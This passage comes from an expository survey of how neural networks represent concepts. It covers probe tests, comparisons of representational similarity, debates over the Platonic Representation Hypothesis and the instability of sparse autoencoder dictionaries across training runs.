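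Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable ways of succeeding. Functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution. Landau and Keren think this makes Shea's theory suitable for language models, which learned but did not evolve. The theory still implies that two identical networks can differ in content, at least for a time.

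### Harding's tests for probes

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding turned some of these ideas into tests researchers can run with probes. She proposed three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and researchers think some of its activity represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

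1. Information: a probe can tell from the activity whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Use: if researchers remove this information from the activity, the network chooses the wrong verb more often.
3. Misrepresentation: if researchers change the activity so that the probe reads "singular", the network continues with "is", as though the sentence were about one key.

The second test excludes probes that find information the network ignores. But removing one kind of information can also damage others, and the network could then perform worse for that reason instead. The third test is more specific because it involves predicting which mistake the network will make. It resembles the interventions researchers use to test for causal abstraction.

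The tests can also distinguish between some rival descriptions. Most plural nouns in English end in "s", so the activity might represent the ending rather than plurality. Researchers can check this with "children", which is plural without an "s", and "bus", which is singular with one. But this works only when they can find examples that fit one description and not the other. The probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 seemed to track truth until the researchers tried conversations about opposite day. For a network that has received only text, "cat" and "thing that writers call a cat" may almost always apply to the same examples. Both descriptions would then pass all three tests, and a researcher would need a theory of function, or some other reason, to choose between them.

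### Why similar structure does not settle it

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to criticise a popular kind of evidence about large networks. Some researchers have found that, as networks improve, they arrange inputs in more similar ways, and have suggested that this is because the networks are all approaching an accurate picture of one reality. The evidence comes from kernel alignment, which measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network and then compares those similarities across networks.

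Suppose two networks both put badly lit horses close to dogs. Their records agree, so the alignment score is high. The shared activity might represent "dog", in which case both networks are mistaken about the horses, or "dog or badly lit horse", in which case neither is. The score would be the same either way. Landau and Keren conclude that the alignment supports only the weaker claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To find out what the structures represent, they recommend studying what the network uses them for in particular tasks.

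Similarity scores can still be useful. If researchers already had good evidence that certain activity in one network represented dogs, a close match could suggest where to look in another network. They would then have to check that the second network used the matching activity in the same way.

### The dispute about position in activity space

Philosophers had a similar argument about much smaller networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed a theory that became known as state-space semantics. A pattern of activity in a brain or network corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each unit, and Churchland held that the point's meaning depends on where it lies in relation to other points. The point for orange, for instance, lies between those for red and yellow. If this is right, two systems share a concept when each has a point in the same position relative to its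 other points.

In 1992 Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland had not explained what "the same position" means for two different systems. A point in a space with three dimensions has no counterpart with the same coordinates in a space with four. No two brains have the same number of neurons, so it seemed that no two people could share a concept. Equal numbers of dimensions would not solve the problem, because one would also have to know that the dimensions stood for the same things. If each dimension gets its meaning from what it responds to, position alone does not explain meaning, and the theory still needs an account of what gives the dimensions their content.

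Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the first part of this objection with experiments, published in full in 2000 as *Content and cluster analysis*. They proposed comparing the distances between points in each space instead of the points' coordinates. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works for networks with two and three hidden units.

| Colour | First network | Second network |
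|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Orange | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Blue | (0, 2) | (4, 2, −4) |

In the first network, the distance is 1 from red to orange, 2 from red to blue and about 2.24 from orange to blue. In the second, the distances are 3, 6 and about 6.71. Each distance is three times as large as in the first network, so the correlation between the two lists is exactly 1, even though the points have different numbers of coordinates in the two networks.

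The real networks learned to sort colour samples into categories such as red and blue, using measurements of the light each sample reflected. Laakso and Cottrell encoded these measurements in several ways, so some networks received very different inputs for the same colour. They also varied the number of hidden units. For each network, they calculated the distance between the hidden activity for every pair of samples, and they correlated these distances across networks. The distances were similar even between networks with different encodings or different numbers of hidden units.

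This was a good answer to the claim that systems with different numbers of dimensions cannot be compared, and it showed that training can lead such systems to similar arrangements. Churchland used early results from this work in a 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore, who responded the following year. But all the networks learned the same categories from the same samples, and some of the similarity may have arisen just because each network had to keep those categories apart. The experiments therefore do not show that people with different experiences would arrive at similar arrangements.

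The score also applies to the whole set of samples, so it is a poor test of whether two networks share any particular concept. A hundred samples give 4,950 distances, and only 99, or 2%, involve any one sample. Two networks could therefore place one colour very differently and still have a high overall correlation.

The experiments did not answer the second part of the objection, about what gives the points their meaning. In the toy example, we could replace red, orange and blue in the second network with the smells of lemon, lime and smoke. The distances would be the same and the correlation would still be 1, but nobody would think the activity for lemon in one network meant the same as the activity for red in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they had given both networks the same colour samples. That information came from the networks' connection to their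 inputs, and the distances could not have provided it.

It is also unclear whether the networks used the distances. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a relation between two patterns of activity represents something only if some operation in the network uses that relation. The final layer of a simple classifier processes one pattern at a time and never measures its distance from another, which is why Cain could change the distances in an image classifier without changing its answers. Mallory points out that transformers are different because their attention heads compare tokens with one another. But each head compares queries and keys computed from the tokens' vectors, not the vectors themselves, so two tokens can be close together in the residual stream but far apart in the respects that a particular head compares.

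## Whether separately trained networks converge on shared representations

If structure in the world leads capable learners to the same concepts, separately trained networks should develop similar representations, even when one is trained only on pictures and the other only on text. The other four views allow for this convergence but give little reason to expect it between networks with different inputs and outputs. This is therefore the first point on which experiments can favour one view over the others, if researchers can agree on what counts as similar.

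### Four measures of similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and record an activity vector for each input. If one network processes text and the other images, each input is a picture with its caption.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, works like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of colour networks, but researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of their sizes.

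Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activity, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one network also have a large one in the other, and its maximum is 1.

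Nearest-neighbour overlap is a less demanding measure. For each input, researchers list the k closest other inputs in each network and calculate the share that appears in both lists.

Suppose that a network represents each of four pictures by a single number. The table compares it with three altered versions. (With one number per input, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two networks' numbers.)

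| Network | Cat, dog, car, lorry | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 4, 6 | – | – | – |
| Flipped and doubled | 0, −2, −8, −12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles moved further from animals | 0, 1, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Car and lorry exchanged | 0, 1, 6, 4 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Yao and colleagues note that CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. RSA also ignores any distortion that keeps the distances between inputs in the same order, and neighbour overlap ignores everything except which inputs are close together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that perfect agreement by CKA implies that the distances have the same order, which in turn implies that every input has the same neighbours, but that neither implication holds in reverse.

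The fourth measure, stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map and tests whether the combined network can still do its task. If the map is linear, the test ignores every invertible linear change of coordinates. Stitching is closer to the causal criterion than the other measures because the later layers have to use what they receive. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi found that early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than later ones. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent evidence that networks can function similarly while their internal representations are misaligned, so a successful stitch does not show that their representations have the same geometry.

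### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks trained on different tasks, data and kinds of input are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and networks are recovering the world that casts them.

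Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They ran the pictures through image networks and the captions through language networks, then calculated neighbour overlap with k = 10. Language networks that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the image networks, but the scores were low in absolute terms. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with the image network DINOv2 and the language network OpenLLaMA, the overlap was 0.135. The two networks therefore shared an average of 1.35 of each picture's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and his co-authors saw only a weak trend when they used CKA.

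They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation available, and training favours simple solutions. They also described an idealised world in which it would have to happen. This world is a series of events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. For two events a and b, let

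PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with probability 0.05, they co-occur five times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is the natural log of 5, about 1.6. Because pictures and sentences both correspond one-to-one to events, their PMI values are the same. Some training methods make the dot product of two vectors approach the PMI of what they represent, so with enough data, the vectors of an image network and a language network trained this way would differ only by a rotation.

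Real captions do not correspond one-to-one to pictures, because many photographs fit "a dog on a beach" and many captions fit one photograph. The argument therefore explains why networks might share something, but not how much they share.

### Scores that rise with size alone

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can appear more alike when they are not. The first is width. With few inputs and many dimensions, chance patterns in the two networks' activity will match. For unrelated random vectors, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. But the chance level of overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of width.

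The second reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, which makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions. They repeated the search over layers after each shuffle and set a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score is below τ. For example, suppose two small networks have a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.22 for the small pair and 0.17 for the large pair, so the small pair now scores as more similar.

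The researchers applied this to the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, with 12 language networks and 17 image networks, which made 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between the language networks' ability and their similarity to image networks. (Procrustes similarity measures how well a rotation can lay one network's vectors over the other's, and the researchers calculated it for a smaller set of pairs.)

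| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by CKA, so the networks share some global structure, but the evidence that they share more of it as they improve mostly disappeared. Under a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between close neighbours, most pairs showed no agreement beyond chance. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on how near they are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

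Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, even if other layers match best. Suppose the large networks' score of 0.50 came from two layers with a chance level of only 0.10, while the threshold of 0.40 came from two other layers. Calibrating the matching layers alone would give 0.44 instead of 0.17. In the LLaMA family of language networks, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its original direction.

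This criticism is convincing for ordinary CKA. But it does not easily explain the second row of the table, because corrected CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer and its trend still disappeared. Whether networks converge in their global geometry is therefore an open question.

### Which neighbours, and how many

Neighbour overlap, unlike CKA, compares only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. They compared networks' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two networks' trees had in common also rose with the networks' ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the same 204 pairs was 0.97.

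The researchers then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original values. Some fall was inevitable because the weighting can only lower a score, but the trend with ability also weakened, for both neighbours and trees.

The evidence about distances is stronger than the evidence about global structure. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and that such links made up about 88% of those the networks shared. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test.

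Shi and colleagues also suggest why two networks might place the same inputs near each other but at different distances. They prove that, in a simple mathematical model, two common training objectives produce the same order of distances but different spacing. If the first objective gives a squared distance of D, the second gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Both networks have learned the same relations between inputs, and only the scale depends on the objective.

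Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of candidate inputs. Koepke and colleagues compared each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions with much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the only inputs similar to a picture of a car may be a few other vehicles, so both networks place the car near them. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the image network can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest in the language network is a caption about the same model of car.

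A larger collection makes this test stricter, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are then much closer to it. When the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. But the stricter test does not explain the whole fall, since pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two language networks, kept overlaps of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Collection size also affects how to interpret the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, which would be 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about fairly broad categories.

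Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language networks, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. Agreement then reached 83% to 92% of the level between two image networks when measured by CKA, which is dominated by the broadest differences between inputs, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA, which takes the whole ordering into account.

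The tendency of more capable language networks to match vision networks more closely may also be ending. Among 55 language networks, recent ones that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not match the vision network DINOv2 as well as the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

### Translation without paired examples

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) defend the broader claim that text, images, sound and recordings of brain activity share an underlying geometry. Much of their evidence comes from translating between embedding spaces. An embedding is a vector a network produces for a whole item, such as a word, sentence or picture.

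The most striking examples use no paired data. If someone has embeddings of many texts from one network and embeddings of different texts from another, the only guide to which vectors belong together is the shape of each collection. For example, red, orange and blue in the comparison of distances between points form a triangle with sides of three different lengths, so there is only one way to match it with a triangle of the same shape. If the sides were equal, any of six matches would fit.

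In 2025 Jha and colleagues used this idea in vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings from one network's space into another's. The translator is trained to produce vectors that a separate classifier cannot distinguish from genuine ones, and to recover the original vector when translating back. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones and kept enough information to reconstruct part of the original texts. Earlier researchers had matched words between languages in a similar way, including English and Finnish, which are not closely related.

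The results are weaker across different kinds of data. Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories with words without using any paired examples, and correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, compared with 10% by chance. Koepke and colleagues note that such experiments use small sets of categories and have not scaled to realistic data. One study found a correlation of only 0.086 between word similarities in a language network and those in electrical brain recordings from people listening to stories. Another study fitted a map on paired data and used it to predict brain responses to words left out of the fitting.

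These results are much better evidence for a geometry shared among text embeddings than for one common to all representations. Text networks are usually trained on overlapping parts of the internet. As with the colours and the smells, a successful translation also shows only that two shapes match.

### When symmetry hides a match

Width and depth can make unrelated networks look similar. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that networks that do equivalent work can also look different.

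The simplest example is a network that represents a compass direction with four units, whose preferred directions are a quarter-turn apart. Each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The first unit's preferred direction can be east or any other direction, as long as the four remain a quarter-turn apart.

| | First unit prefers east | First unit prefers north-east |
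|---|---|---|
| Activity for east | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| Activity for north | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Dot product | 0 | 0.5 |

In both networks, a later layer can recover the direction exactly by subtracting the third unit's activity from the first's and the fourth's from the second's, which gives the input's coordinates along the two preferred axes. Yet the CKA between the networks is only 0.82 when the inputs are north, south, east and west. No rotation of one network's activity produces the other's, because changing the preferred directions changes which units are active together.

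The researchers found the same effect in 1,000 small networks that they trained to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten character. The more two networks' preferred angles differed, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91), but the angles had no clear relation to performance. The effect almost vanishes with many broadly tuned units, although training can reduce a network of 15 units to four effective ones. Differences in preferred angles are also harmless only for tasks in which all directions are equivalent. A network that had to treat north specially might perform better with one arrangement of angles than with the other.

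These low scores are errors if two representations count as the same whenever they do the same job, but if matching representations may differ only by rotation and uniform scaling, the two networks do have different representations.

### What could explain convergence

The best-supported result is that image and language networks agree about broad categories. Even this has at least three possible explanations.

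The first explanation for convergence is that the categories are in the world. The idealised argument from pointwise mutual information (PMI) and the theorem about natural latents both support this. However, the theorem guarantees only shared information, not similar distances or neighbours, so a network could contain every natural latent and still score poorly on all the geometric measures.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained networks share geometry but deny that this geometry reflects the fundamental structure of reality. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar neighbours, such as words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons might too, even though dragons don't exist. Room-temperature water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to one that has been in cold water, so "hot" in this sense describes people's experience rather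 than the water. They attribute the shared geometry to patterns in how people experience the world, which reappear in what people write, photograph or record.

The second explanation is shared data. People choose what to photograph and what to mention in captions. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and sound recordings cover the range that human ears hear. Some of the image networks in the 204 pairs had also learned from captions, which would bring them closer to language networks. Caption training cannot be the whole explanation, because neighbour overlap also rose with ability for DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

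The third explanation is the learning method. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained networks but 0.864 between networks with random weights. Similar architecture can therefore produce a high score before training, though part of that score may come from the width effect that Gröger and colleagues identified. The similarity that remained after training was greatest in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where the networks' reasoning failed. This similarity would not satisfy the causal criterion, because the networks use the shared representations differently.

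Details of training also affect whether networks converge on the same representations. Braun and colleagues show that linear networks can solve the same task with different internal geometries unless their weights are as small as possible. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a similar kind of network, more training data does not remove these differences.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

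Ramidi and Scharp suggest testing networks in a simulated world, where researchers know and control the underlying structure. Researchers could build two such worlds from the same kinds of object, with heavy objects usually red and slow in one but blue and fast in the other. Programs would turn events in each world into pictures for some networks and sentences for others. For each dataset, a program acting as a simulated observer would select which events to record and which properties to mention. Researchers could then vary the world, the observer and the learning method separately.

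| World | Observer | Learning method | What high similarity would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Different | Structure in the world |
| Different | Same | Different | Selection in the data |
| Different | Different | Same | Bias of the learning method |
| Different | Different | Different | Similarity that comes from the test itself |

Every network would have to process the same test scenes, with all combinations of colour, weight and speed equally common. Otherwise, correlations between these properties could make the networks look alike. Researchers would also need to choose the layers in advance, compare the scores with scores from shuffled data and untrained networks, and repeat the measurements with several numbers of neighbours.

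The three causes may also work together, so after the first round of training, researchers could reverse the relation between colour and weight in one world and train its networks again. If red moved away from heavy in both the image networks and the language networks, but stayed where it was in networks that continued training in an unchanged world, the image and language networks' agreement about red and heavy would have come from the world.

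## Whether a network has one correct list of concepts

Similarity scores measure whether two networks arrange the same inputs alike, but they do not list the concepts in either network. If each network had one correct list, researchers could compare two networks concept by concept. Researchers usually make such lists with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activity. The lists vary from one training run to the next, so it is unclear whether one correct list exists.

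### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activity vector x into n strengths, z₁ to zₙ, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder stores a vector of length 1 for each strength and adds these vectors up in proportion to the strengths:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Most versions also add a constant vector. The vectors d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary. Each vector is called an item, a feature or a latent, and there are usually many more items than dimensions in x. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to x while few items are active at once. An older design penalises the total strength of the active items, while the newer TopK design keeps only the k strongest. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an item and describe what those texts have in common.

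Even a fixed dictionary can describe one vector in several ways. Suppose the activity has two dimensions and the dictionary contains the items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first item plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third.

Two dictionaries can also describe the same activity equally well. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one item for each colour and each shape has six items and uses two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with one item for each combination has nine items and uses only one. Training that rewards few active items favours the nine combinations, although the six properties seem more basic.

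### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much a dictionary depends on the random initial weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of about 32,000 items, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired the items of the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the decoder's vectors and once using the encoder's. An item counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

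The runs shared only 42% of their items. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the items in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Two runs on a larger network, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 items, shared 30%. Many unshared items had clear descriptions, so each run left out concepts that people could recognise.

Smaller dictionaries have shown more overlap between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 items on GPT-2. About 52% of the items reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used 8,192 items and three runs on Pythia 70M. They found that 64% of the items appeared in all three runs when 64 could be active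 at once, but 3% did when 256 could. These studies used different networks and tests, but Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active items.

Longer training reduces the share of items that almost never reappear, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activity accurately before training has settled on a dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples of activity from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the items closely matched an item in the reference dictionary. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more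 data eventually leads to the same dictionary, but they assume in the proof that the best dictionary is unique.

The items that fail to reappear still reflect some structure in the network's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable items from different runs occupied much the same low-dimensional region of the activity space, even though the individual vectors differed. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known items, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an item from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane and divided it up differently. Different lists of items can describe such a region, much as different coordinates can describe the same plane.

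### What changes as dictionaries grow

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a dictionary item for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three items instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only make finer divisions by adding items from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Items unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Items similar to existing ones tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the same information was now counted twice. Leask and colleagues also found that large dictionaries contained compounds. When they trained an autoencoder on a dictionary's vectors, it split an item for "Einstein" into items such as "scientist",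 "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task.

Splitting can also leave an item inactive on some inputs that fit its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an item in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". The item for "short" was active instead, and its vector included some of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting this item greatly reduced the network's tendency to name the correct first letter. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of the vector, deleting the rest had no significant effect. They call this absorption, and it occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested. It makes the description sparser because "short" needs one active item instead of two.

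Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that a network's activity is built from a fixed set of atomic features, and that a dictionary of limited size learns the most common ones. They tested this on two networks that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. About 70% of the items in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their items, while the directions found by principal component analysis overlapped by at most 15%.

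Their theory also predicts that a broad item lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary, as happened with an item for words that start with "a". That item was no longer temporarily lost when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active items as the largest, so some splitting may result from allowing too few active items. This is good evidence that common items are reproducible, but weaker evidence about rarer ones, because most of the 131,072 items in the largest dictionary have no counterpart in a dictionary of 4,096.

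### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Several groups have asked when a dictionary must be unique. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order and scale of their items. They adapt a theorem that relies on the spark condition, which requires that no vector have two descriptions with at most k active items. The dictionary with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) fails this condition for k = 2, because (3, 4) equals both 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) and 5(0.6, 0.8). If two dictionaries meet the condition and both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of examples, they are the same. For 16 items with three active at a time, the theorem uses a set of 940,800 examples.

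Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, also try to give the list a fixed order. They train the autoencoder to reconstruct activity as well as it can from its first item alone, from its first two, and so on. They prove that the best solution is unique, including its order, if the spark condition holds, strengths are never negative and the true items can be ranked by how often they occur.

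Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a stable dictionary is not enough if the encoder can still choose different items for the same input. Roughly, they require that for any combination of items that actually occurs, the combined vector be close in length to the list of strengths that produced it. The three-item dictionary breaks this rule because the difference between its two descriptions of (3, 4) is the list (3, 4, −5), which has a length of about 7.1 but produces a vector of length zero. They also require accurate reconstruction and varied combinations of items. The researchers add a penalty that encourages the length condition to hold, allow negative strengths, and use an encoder that refines its answer in several steps.

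The table gives the average cosine between matched items. The artificial-data scores in the first two rows compare learned dictionaries with the true one, and all other scores in the table compare training runs with each other.

| Method | Artificial data | Simpler design, same data | Language-model activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (Song and colleagues) | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Ordered (Wang and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.48 | Less stable overall than a rival method |
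| All three changes (Nelson and colleagues) | 0.999 | 0.606 | 0.797, against 0.813 for TopK |

The methods work much better on artificial data, where the conditions roughly hold, than on real networks. On Pythia 160M, Nelson and colleagues' full method was slightly less stable than an ordinary TopK autoencoder, though allowing negative strengths alone raised the stability score to 0.873. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues' method ordered items more consistently and made roughly the first thousand more stable, but not the rest.

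An average of 0.80 can also include many poor matches. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of the items matched perfectly and the others had a cosine of 0.5. TopK's advantage on artificial data also doesn't carry over to GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of items there were stable with the older design, compared with 52% with TopK. However, the older design's reconstructions were less accurate.

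Peng and colleagues prove the strongest result. Suppose every activity vector is exactly a sum of at most K items from a dictionary that meets a condition like Nelson and colleagues', and every combination of K items occurs with varied strengths. Then any smaller dictionary that also meets the condition and describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least 2K items at once. A dictionary of the same size that never uses more than K items at once must be the original one.

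Ordinary concepts don't meet the requirement that every combination occurs, since nothing is both a cat and a dog. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for broad concepts that contain narrower ones. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has items that are active on nearly the right inputs, but it does not determine those items' vectors.

### Which definitions are allowed

Suppose one dictionary has the items "cat" and "dog", and another has "pet" and "dog", where "pet" means "cat or dog". If nothing is both a cat and a dog, then "cat" means "pet and not dog". The items in each dictionary are therefore enough to define those in the other, even though the two dictionaries share only "dog".

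The definitions also work as arithmetic. If an active item counts as 1 and an inactive one as 0, then pet = cat + dog and cat = pet − dog. A linear readout, such as a linear probe, can therefore recover either pair from the other.

Comparing the items' vectors can mislead here. Suppose the network's activity is (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a dog and (0, 0) for anything else. The first dictionary's vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". In the second dictionary, "pet" must be (1, 0), because it is the only item active for a cat, and "dog" must be (−1, 1), so that adding it to "pet" gives (0, 1). The vector for "pet" is the same as the vector for "cat", so a test that used only decoder vectors would treat the two as the same concept. Lim and colleagues guarded against this error by checking when matched items were active. The median correlation was 0.90, so most of their matches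 seem real.

The situation differs if one dictionary contains a and b, and the other contains a and c, where c is active when exactly one of a and b is active (a XOR b).

| a | b | c = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These dictionaries can also define each other, because b is active when exactly one of a and c is. But no linear readout can recover b from a and c. Suppose a readout multiplied a by w and c by v, and classified b as active whenever the sum exceeded t. Since b is inactive when a and c are both 0, t cannot be negative. Since b is active when only a or only c is, w and v must each exceed t, so w + v must exceed 2t, which is at least t. But b is inactive when a and c are both active, so w + v cannot exceed t.

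A sparse autoencoder whose items were either on or off could not use both of these dictionaries for the same activity, because its decoder only adds vectors. The XOR case is more relevant to comparing two networks or two layers of one network.

| Definitions allowed | {cat, dog} and {pet, dog} | {a, b} and {a, a XOR b} |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming only | Different | Different |
| Linear readouts | Same | Different |
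| Any logical formula | Same | Same |

Definitional equivalence allows definitions that use any logical formula, which is too loose for an engineer who wants to move a linear probe from one network to another. Matching items one by one allows only renaming, so Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% may understate how much the two dictionaries have in common. Some of the items missing from one dictionary might be definable from the items it contains.

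### What a theory is committed to

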